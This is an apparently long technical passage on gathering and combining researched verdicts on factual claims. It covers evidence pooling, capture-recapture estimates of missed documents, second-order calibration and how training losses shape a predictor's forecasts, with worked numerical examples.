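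The choice of searchers matters as well as their number. Only 13 of the 129 lists submitted to TREC-8 involved human intervention, such as rewriting queries or reading results and searching again, but those 13 supplied most of the relevant documents that only one participant found. For researched verdicts, the equivalent is to include someone who phones people or visits archives.

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled documents drawn at random from the pools as relevant, without judging them, and ranked the systems by those labels. The best systems looked like the worst. Later work explained that the random labels favoured documents that many systems retrieved, while the best systems did well by finding documents that the others missed. A researcher who finds the archived document would likewise lose a majority vote because the other researchers missed it.

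Pools can also become too big to judge. The collection that TREC's deep learning track used in 2021 contained so many relevant documents that the assessors exhausted their budget before finding an adequate sample, as Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too Many Relevants*. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), the organisers prefer to judge the pool and then keep judging new candidates suggested by a classifier until relevant documents become hard to find. Stopping once new documents no longer change the verdict would require fewer judgments, but it is risky because the verdict on a refuted claim stays at "true" until somebody finds the one document that overturns it.

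### When missing evidence changes the answer

Another way to gather more evidence is to give one expert more time. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) did this to check *FEVER*, their collection of claims to be verified against Wikipedia. They advised ordinary annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. For 1% of the data, expert "super-annotators" with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Judged against the experts' selections, 95.42% of the sentences the ordinary annotators chose were good evidence (precision), but they found only 72.36% of the evidence the experts found (recall).

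Most cases with low recall involved redundant evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, a super-annotator added 34 sentences, mainly from lists of his films, although one would have been enough. When the team checked 227 examples themselves, only four had the wrong label. Missing evidence therefore seems to have caused few wrong labels in *FEVER*, but its claims are short statements about popular Wikipedia pages, many of which repeat the relevant fact.

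Medical research gives a more direct measure of the harm. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated 2,512 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews, after removing every trial that was not listed in PubMed. About 89% of the trials remained, but in 19% of the meta-analyses the estimated effect, expressed as an odds ratio, changed by at least 5% or became impossible to calculate. Statistical significance changed in 6.5%. The original reviews presumably missed some trials too, so the results of a narrow search may differ even more from those based on all the evidence.

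Claims that need a longer search may be more likely to be false. For *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) examined 661 factual claims from ChatGPT's answers. Annotators could settle 439 of them using five automatically retrieved passages per claim. They searched by hand for evidence on the other 222 and found 76 of those (34%) to be false, compared with 24% of all the claims. After the manual searches, 30 claims remained undetermined.

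### Ruling on the pool

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes a working example of the judging stage. For each of 4,568 real claims, one annotator gathered evidence and gave a provisional verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and that evidence, gave a separate verdict. If the two verdicts differed, as they did for about a quarter of the claims, new annotators repeated both steps. The team discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed.

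Discarding those claims makes sense for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per question, but a trainer estimating full-information verdicts should keep them and record how the judges split. Otherwise, the labels will make questions look more settled than they are.

The team also restricted searches to documents published before the claim and excluded the original fact-checking article as evidence. These rules were hard to enforce, since about 6% of the answers in one part of the collection came from fact-checking sites. A pool should also leave out other people's verdicts, as in any judging stage, and it needs a cut-off date because "all the evidence" would otherwise keep growing. The judges should probably not be told how many researchers found each document, because they might assume that a rarely found document is unimportant.

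Soboroff argues against letting a language model make such judgments. An evaluation can't measure performance beyond that of whoever writes the answer key, so a system better than the judging model would lose marks wherever it was right and the model was wrong. AI models have improved greatly since he wrote, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Human judges and incomplete pools also limit what can be measured, since a predictor that remembers a document outside the pool may lose marks for a correct answer. Using AI agents as additional searchers is less objectionable, because the judges can read whatever the agents find.

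### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The same method, called capture and recapture, can estimate how many documents two independent researchers have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 relevant documents and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second researcher found half of the first researcher's documents, which suggests that the second search catches about half of everything there is. Its 10 documents would then be half the total:

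N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two researchers have 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 documents, so about 4 are still missing.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), who applied the method to medical literature searches, recommend Chapman's version for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here, this gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 25, so between 0 and 9 documents could be missing.

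Spoor and colleagues compared a database search with a hand search for clinical trials in one diabetes journal. They estimated that the journal contained 160 trials, of which the two searches had missed 2 (interval 0 to 6). *Estimating the Horizon of Articles to Decide When to Stop Searching* (Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith, 2007) tested the method as a rule for ending a search.

The estimate is too low when some documents are easy for everyone to find. Let p be the probability that a researcher finds a particular document, and suppose it varies between documents but is the same for both researchers. Each researcher is expected to find N · Mean(p) documents, and N · Mean(p²) of them will be shared. Putting these into the formula gives, approximately,

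N · Mean(p)² / Mean(p²) = N / (1 + Var(p) / Mean(p)²)

which is less than N whenever p varies. Easy documents increase the overlap and make both searches look more thorough than they are. For example, suppose 4 of the 6 shared documents were at the top of everybody's search results. Leaving those out, the researchers found 8 and 6 documents with 2 in common, which suggests 24 others and a total of 28. There would then be 12 documents missing, three times the original estimate. The error goes the other way if the researchers tend to look in different places, because the overlap is then unusually small.

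A trainer can apply the same method to refuted claims instead of documents. If two researchers each check all 100 claims in the running example, each will refute 40 × 0.3 = 12 on average, and both will refute the same claim in 40 × 0.3² = 3.6 cases on average. The formula then gives 12 × 12 / 3.6 = 40, which is the number that all the evidence would refute, although the two researchers together refuted only about 20. A newspaper with one verdict per claim can't make this estimate because it requires two independent verdicts on each claim.

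But the calculation assumes that "false" verdicts are always right and that all refuted claims are equally easy to refute. If 20 of the documents are online and 20 are in the unvisited archive, each researcher still refutes 12 claims, but on average 7.2 of these are the same. The estimate drops to 20 because the overlap gives no information about documents that neither researcher could have found.

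Even a thorough pool leaves some doubt. If the probability of a find really is 0.3 for every document, the probability that a claim is refuted after five researchers have found nothing against it is

0.4 × 0.7⁵ / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7⁵) = 0.10

After nine researchers, it is 0.03. The best label for such a claim is therefore "90% true" or "97% true", and rounding it up to 100% trains the predictor to be overconfident.

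### Combining probabilities

When a trainer has several people's probabilities but not their evidence, the best way to combine them depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose three researchers start from even odds and each concludes that a claim is 70% likely to be true. If they all read the same document, the combined probability is still 70%. If they found different documents, each has separate evidence for the claim, so the combined probability should be higher.

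With independent evidence, each judgment multiplies the odds by the amount that its evidence justifies. If O is the odds of "true" before any research and Oᵢ is the odds that researcher i reports, then

combined odds = O × (O₁/O) × (O₂/O) × (O₃/O)

Here O is 1 and each Oᵢ is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the combined odds are 2.33³ = 12.7, or a probability of about 93%. "Independent" means that once we know whether the claim is true, one researcher's evidence doesn't help us predict another's.

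Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar developed a general version of this idea, the partial information framework, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2016). They treat each forecaster as seeing part of a common body of information and reporting the correct probability given that part. The ideal combined forecast is the probability somebody would give after seeing all the parts. This explains why it often helps to move a group's average forecast closer to 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. Each person stays near the middle because they lack information that others in the group may have.

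How much to extremize depends on how much people's evidence overlaps, which a trainer can't tell from three forecasts of 70%. The trainer can estimate the overlap from how closely people's forecasts move together over many questions, but a shared bias can also make forecasts move together. Search logs are a better guide where they exist, but two researchers who cite different news sites may still have the same evidence if both sites copied one press release.

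The starting odds matter too. If 70% of similar claims are true, a researcher who reports 70% has learned nothing from the search, so three such reports should still combine to 70%, not 93%.

In the running example, the starting probability of "true" is 60%, or odds of 1.5. A researcher who finds nothing against a claim should report 60/88 = 68%, or odds of 2.14. Five such reports combine to odds of 1.5 × (2.14/1.5)⁵ = 8.9, or 90%, the same result as pooling the five searches. If one of the five researchers finds the document and reports 0%, the combined probability is 0%, whatever the other four report. A simple average of those five reports would be 55%.

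The formula fails if the researcher who found the document is slightly less certain. With one report of 5% and four of 68%, it gives 18%. The correct answer is 5%, because four people's failure to find the document doesn't change what it proves. The independence assumption is false here, since the four researchers leaned towards "true" only because they hadn't found such a document. Combining probabilities can't correct this unless the trainer knows what each one was based on.

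### Asking people what others will say

Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that works with plain votes in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than people predicted. In their example, many people wrongly believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many votes for Philadelphia, and the correct answer gets more votes than the group expected.

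On a refuted claim, "false" gets 30% of the votes. Suppose the people who found the document realise how obscure it is and expect 30% to say "false", while the others expect 5%. The average expected share is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%

Since 30% is more than 12.5%, "false" wins, although 70% of the people voted for "true".

The theory assumes that people start with the same beliefs, reason correctly from what they find, and know how others would vote if the claim were true and if it were false. In the example, "false" gets 30% of the votes if the document exists and none if it doesn't. Anyone unsure whether it exists will predict a share between the two. So if the document exists, the average prediction is below 30% and "false" is surprisingly popular. If it doesn't exist, nobody votes "false" but the average prediction is above zero, so "true" is surprisingly popular.

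Real people may not know how often others make mistakes. Suppose nothing refutes a claim, but 10% of researchers misread a page and say "false". If they expect 30% of researchers to say "false" and everyone else expects 5%, the average prediction is 7.5%. The actual share is higher, at 10%, so the method selects "false". It could also select a conspiracy theory that has more believers than other people think.

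This breaks the method's assumptions, because people who knew how often others misread such pages would have expected the 10%. But a trainer who sees only the votes and predictions can't tell a well-informed minority from a confused one. Asking the minority for its evidence would settle the question, and would amount to pooling. The method may be most useful for choosing which claims to pool evidence on. Trainers would have to plan to collect predictions of other people's answers, because few existing collections of verdicts include them. And if none of the researchers found the document, there is no minority to detect.

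### Whether there is one verdict to estimate

All these methods assume that the complete evidence supports a particular answer, but sources often conflict. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, and used GPT-4 to classify the top ten results for each. The results included pages on both sides for 611 claims (19%). Human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of those, about 9% of the total.

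The verdict can still be clear when sources conflict, because one source may be much more reliable than another. The annotators were poor at noticing this and trusted many sources that a media-rating site rates as unreliable. So "all the relevant evidence" has to include evidence about the sources, such as their record of publishing false stories. Without it, judges may disagree where better-informed judges wouldn't.

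Other conflicts come from the question. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned people's search queries into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. For 15% of the claims, one section of an article supported the claim and another refuted it. This happened when the answer depended on a place or time the claim left out. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in Britain and false in the United States. The question has to name the country, because more evidence can't resolve this kind of conflict.

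Some disagreement remains even when the question is clear and everyone has the same evidence. Annotators in that study who read the same Wikipedia sections had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.36, and pairs of annotators checking medical claims for *BEAR-FACT* reached opposite verdicts from the same document. TREC's assessors also differ about which documents are relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) cites earlier work by Voorhees in which the ranking of systems stayed stable when new assessors judged the documents. Disagreements about relevance can average out over many documents, which doesn't happen when judges disagree about the verdict itself.

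The order in which people read the evidence may also affect their verdict. Philosophers have raised a similar problem for full-information accounts of a person's good. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for someone is what they would want for themselves if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that any single point of view could take in all the relevant information. To know what several possible lives are like from the inside, a person would have to experience them in some order, and the earlier ones might change how the later ones felt. Sobel considered having the person forget each life before starting the next, but found problems with that too.

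Their objection mostly concerns experiences, so it has little force against a claim about a state budget. A judge can reread the documents in a different order and find the same totals. The objection has more force when a verdict involves values or impressions, as when people decide whether an article is misleading. A judge who reads the accusation first may read the defence as an excuse. There may be no correct order, and so no single verdict that a careful judge would give.

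A trainer can test for this by giving the same pool of evidence, in different random orders, to several judges who haven't read any of it. This is as close as an experiment can get to Sobel's idea of forgetting. If the verdicts depend on the order, or the judges disagree for other reasons, the full-information verdict is a distribution. In the earlier notation, it is q(E*), where E* is all the relevant evidence that exists, and only judge variance remains. In the version of the example where people sometimes misjudge the evidence they have, 66% of researchers call a refuted claim "true", but only 10% of judges with the document do, so the target would be 10% "true".

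Whether to keep that 10% depends on why those judges disagree. If they overlooked a date and would change their minds if someone pointed it out, they weren't careful, and the target is "false". If they have read everything, heard the other side's reasons and still disagree, the target should include their share.

The labels should also distinguish a 10% that reflects disagreement between judges who have seen all the evidence from a 10% chance that five researchers missed a refuting document. More searching can reduce the chance of a missed document, but it can't settle the disagreement.

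## Deciding how many verdicts to collect for each question

A researched verdict can take hours, so a trainer who can pay for 2,000 of them has to choose between researching 2,000 questions once and researching fewer questions several times. One verdict per question is enough to train a calibrated predictor, but at least two verdicts on some questions are needed to measure how much of the remaining error comes from random variation in the searches and how much from what the predictor has failed to learn about the question.

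### What single verdicts can teach

Single verdicts are enough to teach a predictor to forecast an 88% chance of "true" in the running example, because each one is a random draw from the verdicts on claims that look alike. Extra verdicts on the same claims would lead to the same 88%, but less efficiently. If a trainer collects B verdicts in total, with K on each claim, the variance of the estimated share is

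(0.0216 × K + 0.084) / B

Here 0.0216 is the variance between claims in the share of researchers who say "true", and 0.084 is the average variance of a verdict on one claim. The formula gives the smallest variance when K is 1. With five verdicts per claim, the trainer would need about 1,800 verdicts to match the precision of 1,000 verdicts collected one per claim.

The trainer can't tell from single verdicts, however many there are, whether the claims differ in their chance of a "false" verdict or all have the same 12% chance. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose no question ever repeats, each has one yes-or-no answer, and we assume nothing about how the probability of "yes" varies between questions. Then any valid confidence intervals for those probabilities must stay wide however large the sample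 is. If the probability were exactly 50% for every question, Barber's formula implies that 90% intervals would have an average length of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Assuming that similar questions have similar probabilities would avoid the problem. This assumption is risky for researched verdicts, because an archived document can refute one of two claims that look alike but not the other.

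### What a second verdict adds

If two researchers independently check each claim, the pairs of verdicts do distinguish the two possibilities:

| Verdicts on one claim | The 100 claims | If every claim had a 12% chance of "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "true" | 79.6% | 77.44% |
| One of each | 16.8% | 21.12% |
| Both "false" | 3.6% | 1.44% |

If a share p of researchers call a claim "false", two of them will both call it "false" with probability p². The average of p² over the claims is 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036, and the square of the average p is 0.12² = 0.0144. The difference, 0.0216, is the variance of p between claims. It is also the grouping loss, the part of the predictor's Brier score of 0.1056 that a better-informed predictor could remove. The remaining 0.084 comes from chance in the search and equals half the rate at which the two researchers disagree.

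*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Two doctors will disagree on half of the X-rays if every one is ambiguous, but on none of them if half clearly call for a cast and the rest clearly don't.

They prove that two labels per item are enough to split the Brier score in this way, because p(1 − p) depends only on p and p². Log loss is harder to split because it depends on the whole distribution of p, and each additional label provides information about only one more power of p. For example, a mixture in which 18% of claims have a 43% chance of "false" and the rest have a 5% chance would produce the same proportions of verdict pairs as the running example. Three verdicts per claim would barely distinguish the two, since all three would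 be "false" on 1.5% of claims instead of 1.1%, and reliably detecting that difference would take more than 3,000 claims.

Even the basic calculation needs about 200 pairs of verdicts for the estimate of 0.0216 to be two standard errors from zero. With only 100, the trainer would expect both verdicts to be "false" in 3.6 pairs if the claims differ and in 1.4 if they don't, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two cases reliably.

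These pairs don't have to be in the training data. Ahdritz and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures with one label each, then used 5,000 others, each labelled by at least 50 people, to learn how much people disagree. They grouped these pictures by the classifier's forecasts and recorded the mix of human answers within each group. Their estimates of disagreement became more accurate as they used more labels per picture, with a clear gain beyond two labels. That gain fits the theory, because they measured disagreement with the quantity behind log loss.

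### Letting the model see another answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns the pair calculation into a training method. It compares the model to a student who peeks at somebody else's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by peeking, so the size of the gain measures how much the student didn't know.

Each training example contains a question and two answers drawn independently from the same pool of people. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second after seeing the first. Training minimises the log loss on the pair. After training, the user doesn't need a real answer. They present a possible answer to the model as though an expert had given it, and measure how much this raises the predicted probability that a second expert would say the same.

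In the running example, a trained model would give "false" a probability of 12%. After seeing one "false" verdict, it would know that the claim is one of the 40 refuted ones and raise the probability to 30%. Johnson and colleagues define the model's uncertainty about the true share of people who give answer y as

V(y | x) = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

where p(y | y, x) is the probability of y after seeing one person answer y. For "false" this is 0.12 × (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.0216, the same figure as before. If every claim had a 12% chance of "false", the first verdict would reveal nothing about the second, and V would be zero.

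A calibrated model's forecast equals the average verdict distribution of the questions it treats alike. Second-order calibration also requires the model to correctly estimate how much those distributions vary around the average. This estimate is the variance of p when there are two possible verdicts, and a table of variances and covariances when there are more.

According to the main theorem, a model that is calibrated at predicting pairs of answers is second-order calibrated at predicting the underlying distributions, and every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. The two answers are independent once we know the question, so any covariance between them in the model's forecasts must come from differences between questions that the model can't tell apart.

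Calibrated models have two guarantees. The first is that the true share differs from the forecast by more than √(V/β) on at most a fraction β of questions. This limit can be loose. In the running example, where V is 0.0216, it guarantees only that at least 80% of the claims are within 33 percentage points of the forecast, but all of them are within 18. The second guarantee covers answers that nobody in the pool would give, which the paper calls statistical hallucinations. The probability that an answer y is one of these is at most 1 − p(y | x) / p(y | y, x). For "false" in the same example, the limit is 1 − 0.12/0.30 = 60%, and exactly 60 of the 100 claims are ones that no researcher would call "false".

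Neither guarantee ensures that a verdict is true. On the refuted claims, "true" doesn't count as a hallucination because 70% of researchers give that verdict. If every researcher missed the same document, the two verdicts in each pair would agree, and the model would correctly predict that another verdict would add no information.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. They compared each model's estimated variance with its squared error in predicting the share of labels each class received. In a harder version of the task, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

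| Model | Reported variance | Actual error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Trained on pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The third row shows a common measure of uncertainty, how much eight networks disagree. Their error nearly tripled on the harder task, but their disagreement didn't change. Networks that make the same mistakes can agree and still be wrong about people's judgments. The best pair-trained model matched the eight networks' accuracy of 94.9% on the original pictures.

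In another experiment, a small language model learned to make statements about the digits of π. Each digit could be described correctly in several ways. For example, a 6 could be "the number 6" or "an even number". The model hadn't learned digit 2,506. It gave the statement that this digit is spelled "seven" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% after it was shown somebody else making the same statement. If the model had learned the digit and only the wording had been uncertain, the probability would have changed much less. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the theorem's limit. But the model wasn't perfectly calibrated. For a few malformed statements, the probability fell sharply after the model was shown them, which would never happen with a calibrated model.

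The last experiment is closest to the problem of a hidden document. A model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model was shown it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, a plain imitator would have crossed at random. The pair-trained model's forecast of one expert's path would change if it were given another's, so the researchers' filter rejected the paths across the lake and kept the safe paths around the lake.

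All of these experiments used answers that were artificial or easy to collect. When a question has two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues can also correct a badly calibrated model using a separate set of pairs, without the assumptions that Barber's result would otherwise require. They multiply the model's errors on the two answers in each pair and check whether the average product matches the model's estimated variance. They illustrated this with a million pairs. With a few hundred pairs of researched verdicts, a trainer can estimate the average variance over all questions but probably can't get useful intervals for individual ones.

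### Why the searches must be independent

The calculation works only if the second researcher starts from nothing. Suppose that the second person instead judges the evidence the first one found. On the refuted claims, the two would then always agree, and both would say "false" on 12% of all claims. The formula would give 0.12 − 0.0144 = 0.1056, the entire Brier score. The trainer would conclude that a better predictor could remove all the error, although 0.084 of it depends on what one researcher happens to find. (Shared evidence is the right design for measuring judge variance, which is a different quantity.)

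If 10% of second researchers see the first verdict and repeat it, they inflate the estimate from 0.0216 to 0.030. So researchers shouldn't discuss their questions, and the trainer shouldn't publish any verdicts until all the searches are finished. Both researchers can use the same search engine and read the same top result, provided that other researchers would have found it too, because finding it then depends on the question rather than on one person's luck.

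Asking the same person twice doesn't work either. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that repeated labels from one expert can stand in for labels from several people, which would help projects that can't recruit more experts. This may be reasonable for an image that the expert mislabelled by accident. But someone who has found the archived document will remember it, and someone who missed it will probably search in the same places again.

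### More questions or more verdicts

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, made an early systematic study of whether to buy more labels for existing examples or to label new ones. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained decision trees on the result. When labels were right only 60% of the time, buying more labels for 100 existing examples worked better than labeling new ones, even though the new examples themselves were free. When labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples, labeling new examples worked better.

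The advantage of repeated labels grew when examples were expensive. When an example cost three times as much as a label, five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Relabelling the examples where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for spreading the labels evenly.

The case for collecting repeated labels is weaker for researched verdicts, for two reasons. First, writing down another claim takes almost no time compared with the hours needed to research a verdict. Second, Sheng and colleagues assumed that a label is equally likely to be right on every example, though they noted that real labellers make correlated errors. That assumption fails on the refuted claims, where taking a majority makes the labels worse.

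Later work mostly agrees that the answer depends on how noisy the labels are. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once when examples are cheap, labels are expensive, and workers are good enough. In a test with only 1,500 new examples to choose from, *ActiveLab* (2023) found relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. In the running example, 28% of verdicts are wrong, but collecting additional ordinary verdicts wouldn't correct the mistakes.

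Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, studied a case more like a search for evidence. A model learns which of two poker hands is stronger by seeing who won, which depends on cards that were hidden when the hands were compared. In their tests on images of digits with added noise, repeated labels became more valuable as the noise increased. Repeating labels makes sense for poker because the stronger hand is by definition the one that wins more often. The same reasoning applies to a trainer who wants the modal verdict, but not to one who wants the full-information verdict.

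Two recent results on testing models seem to conflict. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label for each of many items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 labels per item can give more reproducible results.

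In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difference to the choice of score. They simulated human answers based on five real datasets and created two artificial models, one noisier than the other. They then looked for the smallest budget that would show a statistically significant difference between the models. They compared accuracy with measures that use the whole distribution of answers, such as total variation, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer.

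| Dataset | Labels needed, accuracy | Labels per item | Labels needed, total variation | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of AI conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 (posts about work) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 (posts about work) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On most datasets, one or two labels per item worked best for accuracy, and dozens worked best for total variation. The larger numbers are a poor guide for a trainer, because they can leave too few questions to show how a predictor handles different kinds of question. The best design for total variation uses about eight items on the toxicity data and spends nearly its whole budget on a single item on JobsQ3. When Pandita and colleagues looked instead for the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation,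 the best number was between one and eight labels per item on all five datasets.

The simulated models also gave individual answers without stating probabilities, and the team couldn't afford to check the results with new labels. A fast predictor does state probabilities, so a trainer can rank two predictors by their Brier scores on single verdicts. The trainer still needs repeated verdicts to find out how far the better one is from the best possible score.

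A trainer may also want to spend part of the budget on pooled evidence, which gives better labels at several times the price. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on weak labels costing $0.10 each and high-quality labels costing $1 each. Weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture for budgets from $256 to just under $1,024, and high-quality labels alone for budgets above that. These thresholds come from five question-answering tasks and will differ for researched verdicts, particularly because ordinary verdicts share systematic mistakes.

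### A sample budget

Every project has to hold back some questions for testing, and collecting repeated verdicts on those doesn't shrink the training set. Suppose 500 verdicts are available. In the running example, two verdicts on each of 250 claims would estimate the 0.0216 with a standard error of 0.0096, if the overall share of "false" verdicts is already known from the training data. Five verdicts on each of 100 claims would reduce the error to 0.0063. Ten on each of 50 would reduce it only to 0.0056 and cover half as many claims, so five is a reasonable compromise.

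There is a cheaper way to get the same number. The formula V = 0.12 × (0.30 − 0.12) needs only the overall share of "false" verdicts and the chance that a second researcher says "false" after the first one did. The trainer can therefore concentrate the second searches on claims that the first researcher called "false". A budget of 2,000 verdicts might look like this:

| Part | Claims | Verdicts | Purpose |
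|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,300 | 1 each | Learning calibrated forecasts |
| Second searches on training claims | 200 of the 1,300 | 1 more each | Measuring what a better-informed predictor could gain |
| Test set, chosen at random | 100 | 5 each | Comparing forecasts with verdict distributions |

About 156 of the 1,300 training claims would get a "false" verdict. The second searches would cover all of those, plus 44 that got "true", so that the new researchers can't guess the earlier verdict from being assigned the claim. The 156 second verdicts alone would estimate the 0.0216 with a standard error of 0.0044, which is lower than the 500 verdicts in the test set would give. Combining the two sets would reduce the standard error to about 0.0036.

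The trainer should keep the second verdicts out of the training data. They come mostly from claims that somebody has already refuted, so adding them would raise the share of "false" verdicts from 12% to about 14%. If the predictor is large enough to memorise its training verdicts, the forecasts for those 200 claims should come from a copy trained without those claims.

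## Training on single verdicts, majority labels and distributions

The training set in that budget contains one verdict on each of 1,300 claims. The scoring rule largely determines whether a predictor trained on such data learns the distribution of verdicts or only the most common one. Under log loss or the Brier score, the best forecast is the same whether the predictor is trained on single verdicts drawn at random or on full distributions. A reward for matching the verdict teaches it only the most common answer.

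### Why single verdicts can teach the distribution

Suppose researchers give verdict v with probability p(v), and the predictor gives it probability q(v). If a trainer draws one verdict V at random, the log loss is −log q(V). Its average over all possible draws is

Mean[−log q(V)] = −Σ_v p(v) · log q(v)

The right-hand side is the log loss on the whole distribution, so the two methods have the same expected loss for every forecast, and that loss is lowest at q = p. The expected Brier score on single verdicts is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast affects only the first term, so this score is also lowest at q = p.

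The individual training steps do differ. Most classifiers, including language models, compute a number called a logit for each possible answer and convert the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the logits in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. With the whole distribution, the gradient is q − p. With a single verdict it is q − e_V, where e_V has a 1 in the position of the verdict drawn and 0 elsewhere. The average of e_V is p, so the gradients agree on average, but a single verdict adds noise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give its size:

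Mean‖q − e_V‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σ_v p(v)²

The added term, 1 − Σ_v p(v)², is the probability that two researchers disagree. It is 0.42 for a refuted claim in the running example and zero for the 60 claims that everyone agrees on.

Suppose 70% of verdicts on a refuted claim are "true", and the predictor already gives "true" a probability of 70%. Training on the distribution doesn't change this forecast. A single "true" verdict raises the logit for "true" by 0.3 units and a single "false" verdict lowers it by 0.7, so the changes cancel out on average.

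### What each rule teaches

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for matching a researcher's verdict and 0 otherwise, and it answers "true" on a refuted claim with probability π. Its expected reward is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest when π is 1. The model learns to say "true" every time, and nothing in its answers shows that 30% of researchers disagree.

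Majority labels also hide the spread of verdicts, and how much of it they hide depends on the size of the panel. The table shows what a predictor that recognises the refuted claims would learn to output for them.

| Training rule | Output when 70% of researchers say "true" |
|---|---|
| Log loss or Brier score on single verdicts | 70% "true" |
| Log loss or Brier score on the distribution | 70% "true" |
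| Log loss on the majority of three researchers | 78% "true" |
| Log loss on the majority of a very large panel | 100% "true" |
| Absolute error on single verdicts | 100% "true" |
| Reward for matching a single verdict | "True" every time |

None of these rules leads the predictor to answer "false". Getting that answer would require labels based on pooled evidence. The same loss can be used with those labels, by entering a label of "90% true" as a target of 0.9.

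### A test on photographs

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories. They trained the same type of network on 80% of the pictures with different kinds of labels, and compared its forecasts for the remaining pictures with the full distribution of human answers. In the single-label version, they drew a new label for each picture at the start of every epoch, meaning each pass through the training data. The averages over ten repetitions were:

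| Training labels | Log loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.510 | 0.869 | 0.019 |
| One label, redrawn every epoch | 0.505 | 0.870 | 0.019 |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.857 | 0.070 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Chance could easily explain the difference in log loss between the first two rows.

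About 0.154 of each log loss comes from disagreement between people, which no predictor could avoid. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from reporting q when the true distribution is p. This divergence was about 0.36 for the first two methods and 0.57 for majority labels. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this difference.

As a check, the team shuffled the distributions among the pictures before drawing labels. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten categories. Shuffling the verdicts among the 100 claims in the running example would not make the predictor worse, because it cannot distinguish the claims and so can learn only the average verdict.

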